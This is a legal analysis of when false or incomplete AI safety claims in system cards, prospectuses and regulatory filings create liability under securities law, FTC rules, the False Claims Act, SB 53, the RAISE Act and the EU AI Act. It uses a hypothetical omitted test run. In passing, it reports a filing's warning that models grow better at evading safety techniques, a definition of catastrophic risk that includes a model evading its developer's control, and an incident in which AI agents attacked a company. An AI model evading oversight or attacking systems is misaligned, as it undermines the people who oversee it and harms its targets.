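Evidence of disagreement needs more care, because an email from a dissenting engineer shows that its recipients heard her objection, but they may have honestly disagreed. The email is stronger evidence if it contains a specific result that nobody answered. A warning from an outside evaluator can be especially useful because it has a date and a named recipient, and the company cannot dismiss it as an internal quarrel. If an evaluator had told the author on 12 September that Model M completed 30 of the 100 exercises, he would have needed a good reason to publish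 the 10% claim.

#### The cases against Albert Saniger

The SEC and criminal cases against Albert Saniger show what prosecutors consider strong evidence of knowledge. Saniger allegedly told investors in his shopping company, Nate, that AI did work that contractors were doing. *The First Real Test*, a review of the cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that he claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%, while the government alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero".

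Several of the alleged facts concern what Saniger knew rather than what the app could do. He allegedly restricted access to an internal dashboard that tracked automation, and prioritized investors' orders so that they would go smoothly. After a June 2022 news article questioned the company's use of AI, he allegedly continued to say that humans handled only limited tasks, including unusual purchases. If prosecutors prove these facts, he will have difficulty arguing that he honestly misunderstood his own product.

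The indictment contains one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, and prosecutors must prove criminal intent beyond reasonable doubt. The SEC's civil case includes claims under sections 10(b) and 17(a), so the agency could win on part of it by proving only negligence. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Both cases were at an early stage when Quinn Emanuel wrote its review, before late June 2026. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September, and the judge had set a status conference for 5 November. The civil case was slower because the SEC had to serve Saniger in Spain.

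Quinn Emanuel describe the matter as the first about AI disclosures to head towards trial rather than settlement. In an earlier case, the stock-market offering documents of Kubient, an advertising technology company, described successful results for its AI fraud detector, although the SEC alleged that it had analysed "no actual data". Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty to related criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

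There is little room for honest disagreement about an invented test result or an automation rate near zero, but much more about most safety claims. For example, four successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate of 10%, and experts could reasonably argue about the prompt. A case about Model M would therefore depend more heavily on internal messages than the case against Saniger does.

### Knowledge spread across a company

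Model M's engineer knew about the four successes, and the author knew what the system card would say. If nobody knew both, perhaps no individual intended to mislead anyone.

Courts disagree about whether to combine what different employees know when deciding what a company knew. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, did so in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case about a bank that failed to report large cash withdrawals. In securities cases, the Fifth Circuit examines the state of mind of the people who made or approved the statement, or supplied information for it. The D.C. Circuit rejected combining employees' knowledge under the False Claims Act in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), because doing so could make a company liable for fraud when none of its employees knew that anything was wrong.

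Investors don't always have to name the person who knew a claim was false. When the Seventh Circuit reconsidered the Tellabs case in 2008, it gave the example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, and reasoned that someone senior enough to know the truth must have approved the announcement. The Ninth Circuit also accepts that some facts are so important to a business that it would be "absurd" to think its managers did not know them. A single run of 20 exercises probably isn't prominent enough to support that inference, but a result that triggered a halt under the developer's safety framework might be.

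If the author learned about the run only after publication, his liability under Rule 10b-5 for the original statement would still depend on what he knew on 15 September. Some courts, however, recognise a duty to correct a statement that the speaker later discovers was false when made. If the engineer told him about the run on 1 October and he repeated the 10% claim to investors the next day, he would be making a new statement with knowledge of the run.

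### Avoiding knowledge by testing weakly

A developer that suspects its model is dangerous can improve its chances of a clean result by testing less. If Model M's true success rate is 20%, the chance that every attempt fails is about 51% with three attempts, 11% with ten, and 0.2% with 29. If every attempt failed, the developer could truthfully say that it had never seen the model succeed.

Weak testing alone doesn't prove fraud. The developer may have had little time or money, or may have misunderstood the statistics. The False Claims Act's "deliberate ignorance" covers worse conduct, in which someone is aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoids learning the truth. An email that said "stop at ten, more runs will only cause trouble" would be strong evidence of this. So would canceling a larger test just after the engineer warned that the first prompt was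 too weak.

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. The Supreme Court treated this as wilful blindness, which requires believing that a fact is probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer would be doing something similar if it hired an outside evaluator but withheld the prompt it knew worked best.

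Rule 10b-5 is less reliable against a developer that avoids measuring the risk that its claim will mislead people, because an investor has to show that this risk was obvious to the developer, and the developer can say that it wasn't. Avoiding measurement does not help under laws that do not depend on what the developer knew. For example, the Federal Trade Commission requires a reasonable basis for a claim before publication, so ignorance would not excuse a developer that advertised "fewer than 10%" without enough evidence.

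Requiring knowledge protects developers that make honest errors. Researchers often revise their results, and a developer that feared a fraud case over every such error might publish much less. The drawback is that a careful developer, which runs more tests and keeps better records, also creates more evidence of what it knew. Section 11 avoids rewarding ignorance in this way, but it makes companies liable for honest mistakes.

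### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic became subject to Section 11 when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on 26 October, contains a preliminary prospectus, which describes the company and the offering to investors. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the filing is 335 pages long. Its safety statements include facts, opinions and warnings, and a court would treat each kind differently.

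Some passages in Anthropic's IPO filing make factual claims. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the filing describes guardrails and trusted-access programmes designed to block misuse. That description would be false if the programmes did not exist. A single successful jailbreak would not refute it, because a safeguard designed to block misuse can still fail. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the statement that Anthropic's models "write a large and growing share of our code" and reports that, according to the filing, they increasingly perform its safety research. Anyone with access to the company's records could check both claims.

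Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the sentence "We believe that frontier AI companies must invest in safety and alignment". This is an opinion about what companies should do, so an investor would struggle to prove it false even under Section 11. If Anthropic had written "we believe our evaluations would detect a dangerous model", then under the *Omnicare* decision on opinions, the sentence would have implied that the company had a reasonable basis for saying so.

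The warnings relate most directly to evaluations. Boston 25 News quotes one that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Another, in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), is that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Emergent capabilities are abilities that appear in a model and that its developer did not plan. Neither warning makes a definite prediction, so no later test result could show it to be false. Either could still mislead if it left out something that had already happened.

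Section 11 applies to a registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so the October wording may not be the wording that matters for liability. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed an updated version in November. The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), but this did not mean that the agency had checked its safety claims. According to the prospectus, no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents.

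The offering has closed. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it totalled 1,127,000,000 shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Section 11 damages cannot exceed the offering price, so that total is the most buyers could theoretically recover under it. An investor who paid the opening market price of $111.50 and sued while still holding the shares, then worth $60 each, could recover at most $23 a share, the difference between $83 and $60. If the shares were worth $90, the investor would recover nothing under Section 11 despite losing money.

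The stricter knowledge requirement still applies to statements made outside the registration statement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as much time to train and release its models as it needed to be confident in their safety. To challenge this promise under Rule 10b-5, an investor would need evidence that he did not mean it when he said it. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the October filing that Anthropic will not slow the industry's frontier on its own. An investor might quote that against Amodei, but a company that generally refuses to slow down alone could still delay a particular model it considered unsafe.

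Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down the danger of AI quite a lot. A court would care less about the tone than about whether the filing left out a particular fact. Moran mentions a separate lawsuit in which advocacy organisations allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Proving this would not show that the prospectus was false, because a company can know its product is dangerous and describe the danger accurately.

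### Warnings about things that have already happened

Courts disagree about when a company misleads investors by warning that something "could" happen after it already has. In 1996, a federal judge in New York compared such a warning to telling a hiking companion there might be a ditch ahead while knowing the Grand Canyon was one foot away.

Facebook's investors argued that its annual report for 2016 was misleading because it warned only that people might misuse its users' data. Facebook already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2023 that the warning could be misleading even though the company did not yet know how much the misuse would harm it. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding the question.

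The Sixth Circuit was less sympathetic to the investors in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), who accused KFC's owner of warning that food-safety problems might arise in China when they already existed. It reasoned that people read risk warnings as statements about the future and do not infer that nothing has gone wrong yet. This is sensible for broad warnings that every restaurant company makes, but less convincing when a company warns about one specific event that its managers know has occurred.

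Anthropic's filing acknowledges that some events have already happened, so investors could hardly complain that the company presented them as mere possibilities. Nolan quotes its statement that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with AI, and Hindustan Times reports that it cites the recent cybersecurity incidents.

A harder case is the warning, also quoted by Nolan, that Anthropic's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result" of the models getting better at evading some safety techniques. If internal tests had already shown a serious decline by 18 November, "may" could have misled investors. The investors would need an undisclosed result from before the effective date, but under Section 11 they would not have to show that anyone who wrote the prospectus had seen it. Anthropic had raised its published rating of alignment risk from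 "very low" to "low" a few months earlier, citing greater uncertainty. That would not be enough, because the change was public and greater uncertainty about the risk does not by itself show that Anthropic had become less able to measure alignment.

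## Whether the error would have mattered to people relying on the claim

Suppose an investor has shown that Model M's system card was misleading, and that its author knew about the run in which the model completed four of 20 exercises. The developer can still argue that nobody would have acted differently if the card had been accurate. Most of the laws involved cover only material falsehoods, so the court has to decide whether the error was important enough, and to whom. The law has separate tests for shareholders, customers and government agencies, who may read the same sentence for different reasons.

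### The reasonable investor

The test of what matters to investors comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc., et al. v. Northway, Inc* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC and wanted to acquire the rest of its business in exchange for National's own securities. The two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve the deal, and one shareholder complained that their joint statement left out important facts. The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this bar was so low that managers would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, because it significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The shareholder does not have to prove that the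 fact would have changed anyone's vote.

One of the omissions resembled Model M's. The companies reported that an investment bank considered the deal fair, partly because shareholders would receive securities worth substantially more than their shares. They left out a letter in which the bank valued some of those securities at $3.50 each, when the market price was $5.25. Holders of common shares gained 22% at the market prices in the statement, but only 2% at the bank's figure. The appeals court complained that the companies had published the good news and omitted the bad. The Supreme Court thought the matter less clear and left it for trial, because the bank had already used the lower figure when it called the deal fair. Model M's omission is harder to excuse, since nothing in the system card suggests that its conclusion took the second run into account.

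The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v Levinson* (1988) extended the test to Rule 10b-5. Basic, an industrial manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although its officers had been discussing one with another company. The appeals court held that denying the talks made them material. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a false statement about an insignificant fact does not violate the rule. For example, if the system card dated Model M's first test 1 September instead of 31 August, anyone with the test log could prove the statement false, but few investors would care.

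### Probability and magnitude

Merger talks often fail, so the Court also had to decide when an uncertain event becomes material. It told judges to balance the probability of the event against the size of its effect on the company. A small company usually ceases to exist when a larger one buys it, so even early talks may be material.

Suppose Model M's developer is worth $5 billion, and the second run raises the estimated yearly chance of one very costly misuse from 0.5% to 2.5%. In that event, a criminal uses the model in an attack that costs the developer $4 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The developer has also failed to mention a billing fault, which has an 80% chance of costing it $10 million in refunds. The expected losses are:

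- Added risk of misuse: (0.025 − 0.005) × $4 billion = $80 million
- Billing fault: 0.8 × $10 million = $8 million

The small rise in the chance of a disaster outweighs the likely fault by ten to one, which is why "it probably won't happen" is a weak defence when the possible loss is most of the company's value. The Court did not require judges to do this multiplication, and it set no amount at which a fact becomes material.

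The formula can't settle a dispute about the probability. The developer's experts might say that the simulated networks lacked the defenders real networks have, so the second run raises the chance of a disaster by only 0.02 percentage points. The added expected loss would then be $800,000, a hundredth of the first estimate. More exercises would measure Model M's success rate more precisely, but they would not show how many criminals will get past its safeguards or how well their targets will defend themselves.

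A jury would still have to decide what a reasonable investor would have thought of the run at the time. In merger cases, the Court suggested looking for signs of interest at the highest levels of the company, such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers. For Model M, the equivalent might be an emergency meeting of the release committee or a request for more insurance. Such evidence would make it hard for the developer to call the risk negligible, though it would not show that the high estimate was right. A serious disagreement among experts might also matter to investors, who could pay less for the shares because the risk was so uncertain.

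### Matrixx and statistical significance

The developer might argue that four successes are too few to matter to anyone. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam, a nasal cold remedy that accounted for about 70% of its sales. Investors accused the company of hiding evidence that Zicam might destroy users' sense of smell. According to National Law Review's *Pharmaceutical and other companies beware new Supreme Court decision weighs adverse event*, three medical professionals and researchers had allegedly told Matrixx about more than ten such patients, and nine people had sued the company in four product liability cases.

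Matrixx told investors that its revenue would grow by 50%, and later by 80%. It also said that the safety of Zicam's main ingredient was well established (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2011). The Court paid particular attention to a press release, quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court rejects statistical significance as bright line test for materiality*, in which Matrixx suggested that studies had shown that Zicam did not cause loss of smell. On the facts alleged, Matrixx had conducted no such studies. The investors said that their shares lost value when the suspected link between Zicam and loss of smell became public, according to Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule*.

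Matrixx argued that drug companies needed a predictable way to know which reports of possible side effects they had to disclose. Companies receive thousands of these reports every year, as SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2011) explains, and the complaints about Zicam were few compared with its number of users. Matrixx proposed a fixed rule that reports could not be material unless they were statistically significant, meaning that chance was an unlikely explanation for the number of cases.

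The Court unanimously refused to require statistical significance. Doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might do so too. Pink Sheet notes that the Court cited, as an example, a 2009 letter in which the Food and Drug Administration warned Matrixx about 130 reports of lost smell. The Court also relied on *Basic*, where it had rejected a rule that merger talks become material only when the companies agree on price and structure. Such rules are easy to apply, but they exclude information that investors would care about.

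Under the ruling, a company does not have to disclose a complaint just because it exists. Judges must consider the complaint's source, content and context. In Matrixx's case, the allegations together suggested a serious risk to the commercial future of its leading product, Zicam, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court determines materiality standard adverse event reports*. The Court allowed the lawsuit to continue but did not decide whether Zicam had harmed anyone.

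Model M's second run is not statistically significant evidence against the 10% claim, but under *Matrixx* the developer cannot have the case dismissed on that ground alone. The source of the result is the developer's own staff, who used exercises from the same list, and its content is a success rate twice the threshold. On context, Faegre Drinker's *Matrixx catches a cold linking FDA and SEC obligations* lists two relevant factors: whether the company has made positive safety statements that the bad reports would put in perspective, and how important the product is to the company's performance. The first factor favours the investor, because the developer had published ten failures as evidence of safety. The second depends on how much the developer earns from Model M.

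In one respect, the investor's evidence would be stronger than that in *Matrixx*. Model M certainly completed four exercises, and only its success rate is uncertain, whereas the doctors could not be sure that Zicam had caused any patient's injury. But the exercises harmed nobody, while the Zicam reports described injured people.

Winning on materiality would not prove the 10% claim false, because investors can have good reason to care about evidence that would not persuade a scientist. Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* agrees that investors should not have to show a statistically significant number of reports, but argues for a narrow reading of the Court's remarks about how to prove that a drug causes harm.

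### Consumers and government buyers

The Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception defines a material claim as one likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or how they use it. The agency presumes that explicit claims and claims about health and safety are material, though a company can offer evidence that consumers did not care. The agency does not have to show any effect on a share price. If the developer advertised the 10% figure to small businesses, an owner who knew about the second run might still buy Model M but refuse to let it work unattended on her network. That change in how she used the product would be enough to make the claim material.

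In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that Kraft had exaggerated the calcium in its cheese slices. Kraft argued that the difference was too small to affect purchases, but survey evidence showed that calcium was important to most buyers. A regulator could similarly survey Model M's business customers, who may care more about network attacks than the developer assumes.

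The False Claims Act covers falsehoods that have a "natural tendency to influence" a government payment or are capable of influencing one. In *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a teenager had died after treatment at a mental health clinic. Her parents discovered that only one of the five professionals who treated her was properly licensed. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, using codes for specific kinds of therapy, without revealing that its staff were unqualified.

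The Court held that such half-truths can violate the Act, but it called the materiality requirement "demanding". A contract term is not material just because the government labels it a condition of payment, or because a breach would let the government refuse to pay. The Court reasoned that otherwise a health-care contractor could be liable for using foreign staplers when its contract required American ones. If the government knows about a breach and still pays in full, that is very strong evidence that the term was not material.

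Suppose a federal agency's contract for Model M requires a success rate below 10%, and an evaluator tells the agency that the model completed 30 of 100 exercises. If the agency keeps paying, a whistleblower will struggle to argue that the figure influenced its decision to pay. The whistleblower would have a much better case if the agency had cancelled another supplier's contract over a similar result.

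### System cards that nobody reads

Some system cards are nearly 200 pages long, and few shareholders have probably read them. An error in one can still be material, because the test concerns a reasonable investor rather than a typical one. But a plaintiff suing under Rule 10b-5 must also prove reliance, meaning that the falsehood was connected to their own decision to buy or sell.

In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court made reliance easier to prove for shares that trade on a well-developed market, where prices generally reflect public information. If analysts read Model M's system card and raise their estimates of the company's value, courts presume that everyone who then buys at the market price relied on the card indirectly. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price, or that a particular investor would have bought anyway. Justice Byron White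 dissented from this part of the ruling, objecting that courts had no staff economists and no way to test the market studies behind the theory.

The presumption of reliance is easier to rebut when the statement is vague. In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the Supreme Court told judges to consider how generic a statement was when deciding whether it had affected the share price. "We take safety seriously" probably wouldn't have affected the developer's share price, but an analyst could use a claim that the model completes fewer than 10% of the exercises. The presumption does not cover people who bought shares privately before a listing, since no public market set their price. They would have to show that they had read the claim or heard it from someone else.

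### What general warnings tell the market

The developer could also argue that investors already knew the truth. *Basic* allows this defence if accurate news had credibly reached the market and removed the effect of the false statement. The developer might quote a warning from its annual report that its models "may have cyber capabilities our tests do not detect". But this warning is about capabilities that tests miss, and the second run had detected one.

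Omitting a fact may not matter if the statement discloses something close enough to it. In *TSC*, one complaint was that the joint statement did not mention that National's president also chaired TSC's board. The U.S. Supreme Court was not convinced that his title added anything important, because the statement prominently disclosed that National owned 34% of TSC and had nominated five of its ten directors. If Model M's developer had written that "a later test with a better prompt produced several successes", the exact count might likewise have added little.

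Investors often complain that companies describe existing AI problems as hypothetical. Shah, Riper and Nasta identified 51 AI-related securities class actions in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, and 18 of them alleged a failure to disclose risks or limitations. In one of those 18, investors said that the advertising company The Trade Desk kept describing AI risks in general terms after its new platform had run into difficulties. These are allegations, and Shah and colleagues caution that most AI-related cases are still at an early stage.

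### Danger to the public and losses to shareholders

A catastrophic risk to the public can be a smaller risk to investors, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If an attack using Model M caused $20 billion of damage and the developer, worth $5 billion, had to pay for all of it, the shares would be worthless. An attack that caused $200 billion of damage would cost shareholders no more, although the public would suffer ten times the harm.

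*Matrixx* does not remove this limit, because the danger to Zicam's users was material to investors through its effect on sales. Investors' financial interests were also at issue in some of the lawsuits about AI products that Shah and colleagues describe. Investors in Evolv, which sells security scanners, complained that its product failed to detect certain weapons, but they were suing over the value of their shares rather than the danger to people in buildings that used the scanners.

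A public safety regulator could care about an error that doesn't affect the company's profits. California's SB 53, for example, forbids "materially" false statements about catastrophic risk. The judgments below are illustrative because courts have not yet decided such cases.

| Error | Material to a safety regulator? | Material to an investor? |
|---|---|---|
| A free research model helps novices grow a virus much more than its system card admits | Yes | Perhaps not, unless lawsuits or penalties are likely |
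| An outside evaluator tested a model for two days, but the developer said four weeks | Probably, because the result deserves less trust | Probably not on its own |
| Model M exceeds 10%, and the developer's framework would therefore delay its release | Yes | Yes, if Model M was to bring in much of the company's revenue |
| A model does worse than reported on ordinary coding work | Probably not | Yes, if many customers pay for coding |

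The third error matters to both because a safety threshold can have commercial consequences. For example, a false claim that a model is below OpenAI's Critical level could hide both a danger and a costly halt in development.

### Evidence that people relied on the claim

Procurement documents may provide the most direct evidence of reliance. If a bank's contract required a success rate below 10%, or its purchasing committee cited the system card, the developer could hardly say the figure did not matter to its customers. But a term the bank copied from a standard form and never checked would be weaker evidence than an email rejecting another model for failing the same test.

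A developer's release rules can show what it considered important. Under one such rule, any success in Model M's first run would block publication. An investor would still need to connect the second run to the company's value, for example by showing that more safeguards would have delayed a profitable release.

Price movements can supply that connection. Economists use an *event study* to separate the effect of news on a share price from the effect of the wider market. Suppose the developer's shares fall by 9% on the day a newspaper reveals the second run, while the market falls by 2%. If the shares usually move one and a half times as much as the market, the market accounts for a fall of 3%. The remaining 6% is unexplained, which is $300 million for a company worth $5 billion.

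Other news could still have caused the fall. Polek describes how Salesforce's shares dropped in February 2026 despite strong results, because investors feared that AI would disrupt the software business. Other software companies also lost billions of dollars in value, and the market recovered much of its loss the next day. If the newspaper had revealed the second run during such a panic, it would be hard to tell how much of the fall came from Model M.

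A small fall may also go undetected. If the unexplained part of the share price's daily movement has a standard deviation of 2%, an economist using the usual 5% significance level would attribute any unexplained fall smaller than about 4% to chance. A fall of 3% would not be statistically significant, although it would have cost shareholders $150 million.

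## Laws that forbid false statements about AI risk

A false claim about a free research model could endanger the public without giving any shareholder or customer grounds to sue. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has forbidden certain developers to make false statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone lost money by believing them.

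### What SB 53 forbids

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer must also, together with its affiliates, have had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented or followed their own safety frameworks.

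Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning here. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, explains that the model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
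- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

Suppose Model M's developer is a large frontier developer. Its claim that the model completes fewer than 10% of a set of network-attack exercises falls under the first ban only if it is also a statement about catastrophic risk. The claim probably meets that condition if the developer cites the ten failed attempts in the system card as evidence that Model M could not carry out a billion-dollar attack on its own. Using the figure only to reassure shopkeepers that the model can't break into their payment systems probably would not be enough.

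Whether the developer violated the second ban depends on what it promised. If its framework required it to report every test run, and it left out the second run, in which the model completed four of 20 exercises, then a statement in the system card that it had tested Model M "as our framework requires" would be false, however weak the model was. The omission would also be a separate violation, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks.

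### The good-faith exception

Neither ban applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so an honest but careless one can still break the law. In practice, this is close to a negligence standard and stricter than Rule 10b-5, which requires investors to prove intent or recklessness.

If whoever wrote Model M's system card did not know about the second run, he wrote in good faith. Whether he was reasonable might depend on whether the company had a system for collecting test results before publication. He might instead have known about the run but thought the new prompt had given the model hints. That judgment would look reasonable if he had read the prompt and asked for a repeat, but much less so if he had only assumed there were hints. If he hid a result that he believed, the exception could not apply.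 Courts usually expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies, but none has yet decided whether SB 53 works this way.

The exception was not in the bill when the committee first approved it, by ten votes to none. The committee's later analysis, dated 11 September 2025, lists it among the changes legislators made to answer the bill's opponents. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

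Even after the concessions, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations considered a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also objected to the revenue threshold, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

### What developers must publish

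A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it sets and assesses thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and responds to serious incidents. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day of its release, and a system card can serve as one. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic information such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses.

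This duty could matter more to Model M's second run than either ban. If the run was part of an assessment that the framework called for, its result arguably belonged in the report, even if omitting the ten failures was not misleading in itself. The developer could reply that the law requires a summary, which doesn't have to list every run. That reply would be stronger if the missing run agreed with the published one.

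Developers may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years. Model M's developer could probably redact the prompt that made the model better at attacking networks. It would struggle to justify removing the number of successes, since a criminal would learn little from "four of 20".

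### Penalties, and the gap for smaller developers

Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk violates the first ban but faces no penalty under that section.

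Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* notes that SB 53 gives injured people no right to sue, and that the attorney general must balance enforcing it against many other responsibilities. A customer who lost money after paying for Model M might still try to sue over a breach of SB 53 through California's consumer law, although the company would argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general. Parents used the consumer law to sue over a breach of a labelling rule in the baby-food case *Davidson v. Sprout Foods*.

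For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a company that repeats a false claim in a system card, a blog post and an interview might face three penalties or only one.

The bans and the penalty did not change in the 2026 legislative session. In August, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be broadened to cover models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September, Newsom instead signed two bills on outside verification. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence from 2029, and SB 813 provides for independent organisations to assess AI systems (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy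 Regulation*). SB 813 adds a chapter to another part of California law (LegiScan, *CA SB813*) and does not change the wording of SB 53.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in the documents it required, and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Later amendments brought the Act much closer to SB 53 and cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

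According to Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, the amended Act requires developers to publish a framework and a transparency report, as California does. Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements in these submissions. Pao and colleagues mention neither a knowledge requirement nor a good-faith exception, either of which could decide a case about an honest mistake.

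Under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from any company that provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

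The AI Act does not require materiality for this offence, but the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach when it sets the fine. A trivial error should therefore bring a small fine or none.

| Law | State of mind | Must the error be material? | Who must receive the statement | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None stated, but a good-faith and reasonable statement is exempt | Yes | Nobody in particular | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
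| RAISE Act, as amended | No knowledge requirement in Pao and colleagues' account | Yes | The state, for confidential summaries and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intent or negligence | Not stated, but gravity affects the fine | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A misleading system card would not in itself break the European rule on information, because the developer addressed it to the public, not to the Commission. But the Commission could ask Model M's developer for the results of every network-attack test of version 1.0. If the developer reported only the ten failures and left out the second run, its answer would be incomplete. It could then be fined, even if the second run would not have changed anyone's view of the model. If the developer's turnover were €1 billion,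 the maximum fine would be €30 million.

This avoids a problem investors face under Rule 10b-5(b), where a pure omission isn't enough for liability. But the Commission has to ask the right question. If it asked only for "the results in your system card", the developer could answer truthfully without revealing the second run.

### Whether liability teaches developers to be vague

Laws that forbid false statements may discourage developers from making precise statements. If Model M's developer claims "fewer than 10%", the claim can be proved false, but "we are comfortable with Model M's cyber capabilities" hardly can be. The developer's lawyers may therefore prefer the second statement, even though it gives readers almost no information.

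The problem would exist even if every developer were honest. Suppose a careful company publishes a system card with 40 numerical claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. It should expect two to be wrong, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

The good-faith exception should protect the company from a penalty, but the company may have to produce records and pay lawyers to show that it applies. Suppose each precise claim carries a 5% chance of an investigation that costs $3 million and ends in a $1 million penalty. Publishing the claim then costs an expected $200,000. A vague claim costs nothing, so if no customer will pay more for the precise one, a company that cares only about profit will choose the vague one.

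Careful companies are the most exposed under these laws because they run more tests and publish more details. Over time, they might copy competitors that test and publish less, and the public would know less about all of them.

Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, tell companies that "plain, nontechnical language" is safer in public statements because a court is less likely to measure it against a statutory or industry definition. They also recommend checking statements for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable claim. This is sensible advice for a client, but a reader trying to check a safety claim needs the technical definitions and the exact scope.

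#### The duty to publish

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that a law punishing only false statements would make silence the safest choice, but SB 53 also punishes silence. A large developer must describe its thresholds, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and report the results. If it publishes nothing, it faces the same maximum penalty as for a false statement.

Anthropic made a related argument when it supported the bill. It wrote that without a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A shared duty to publish keeps careful developers from losing an advantage to secretive ones.

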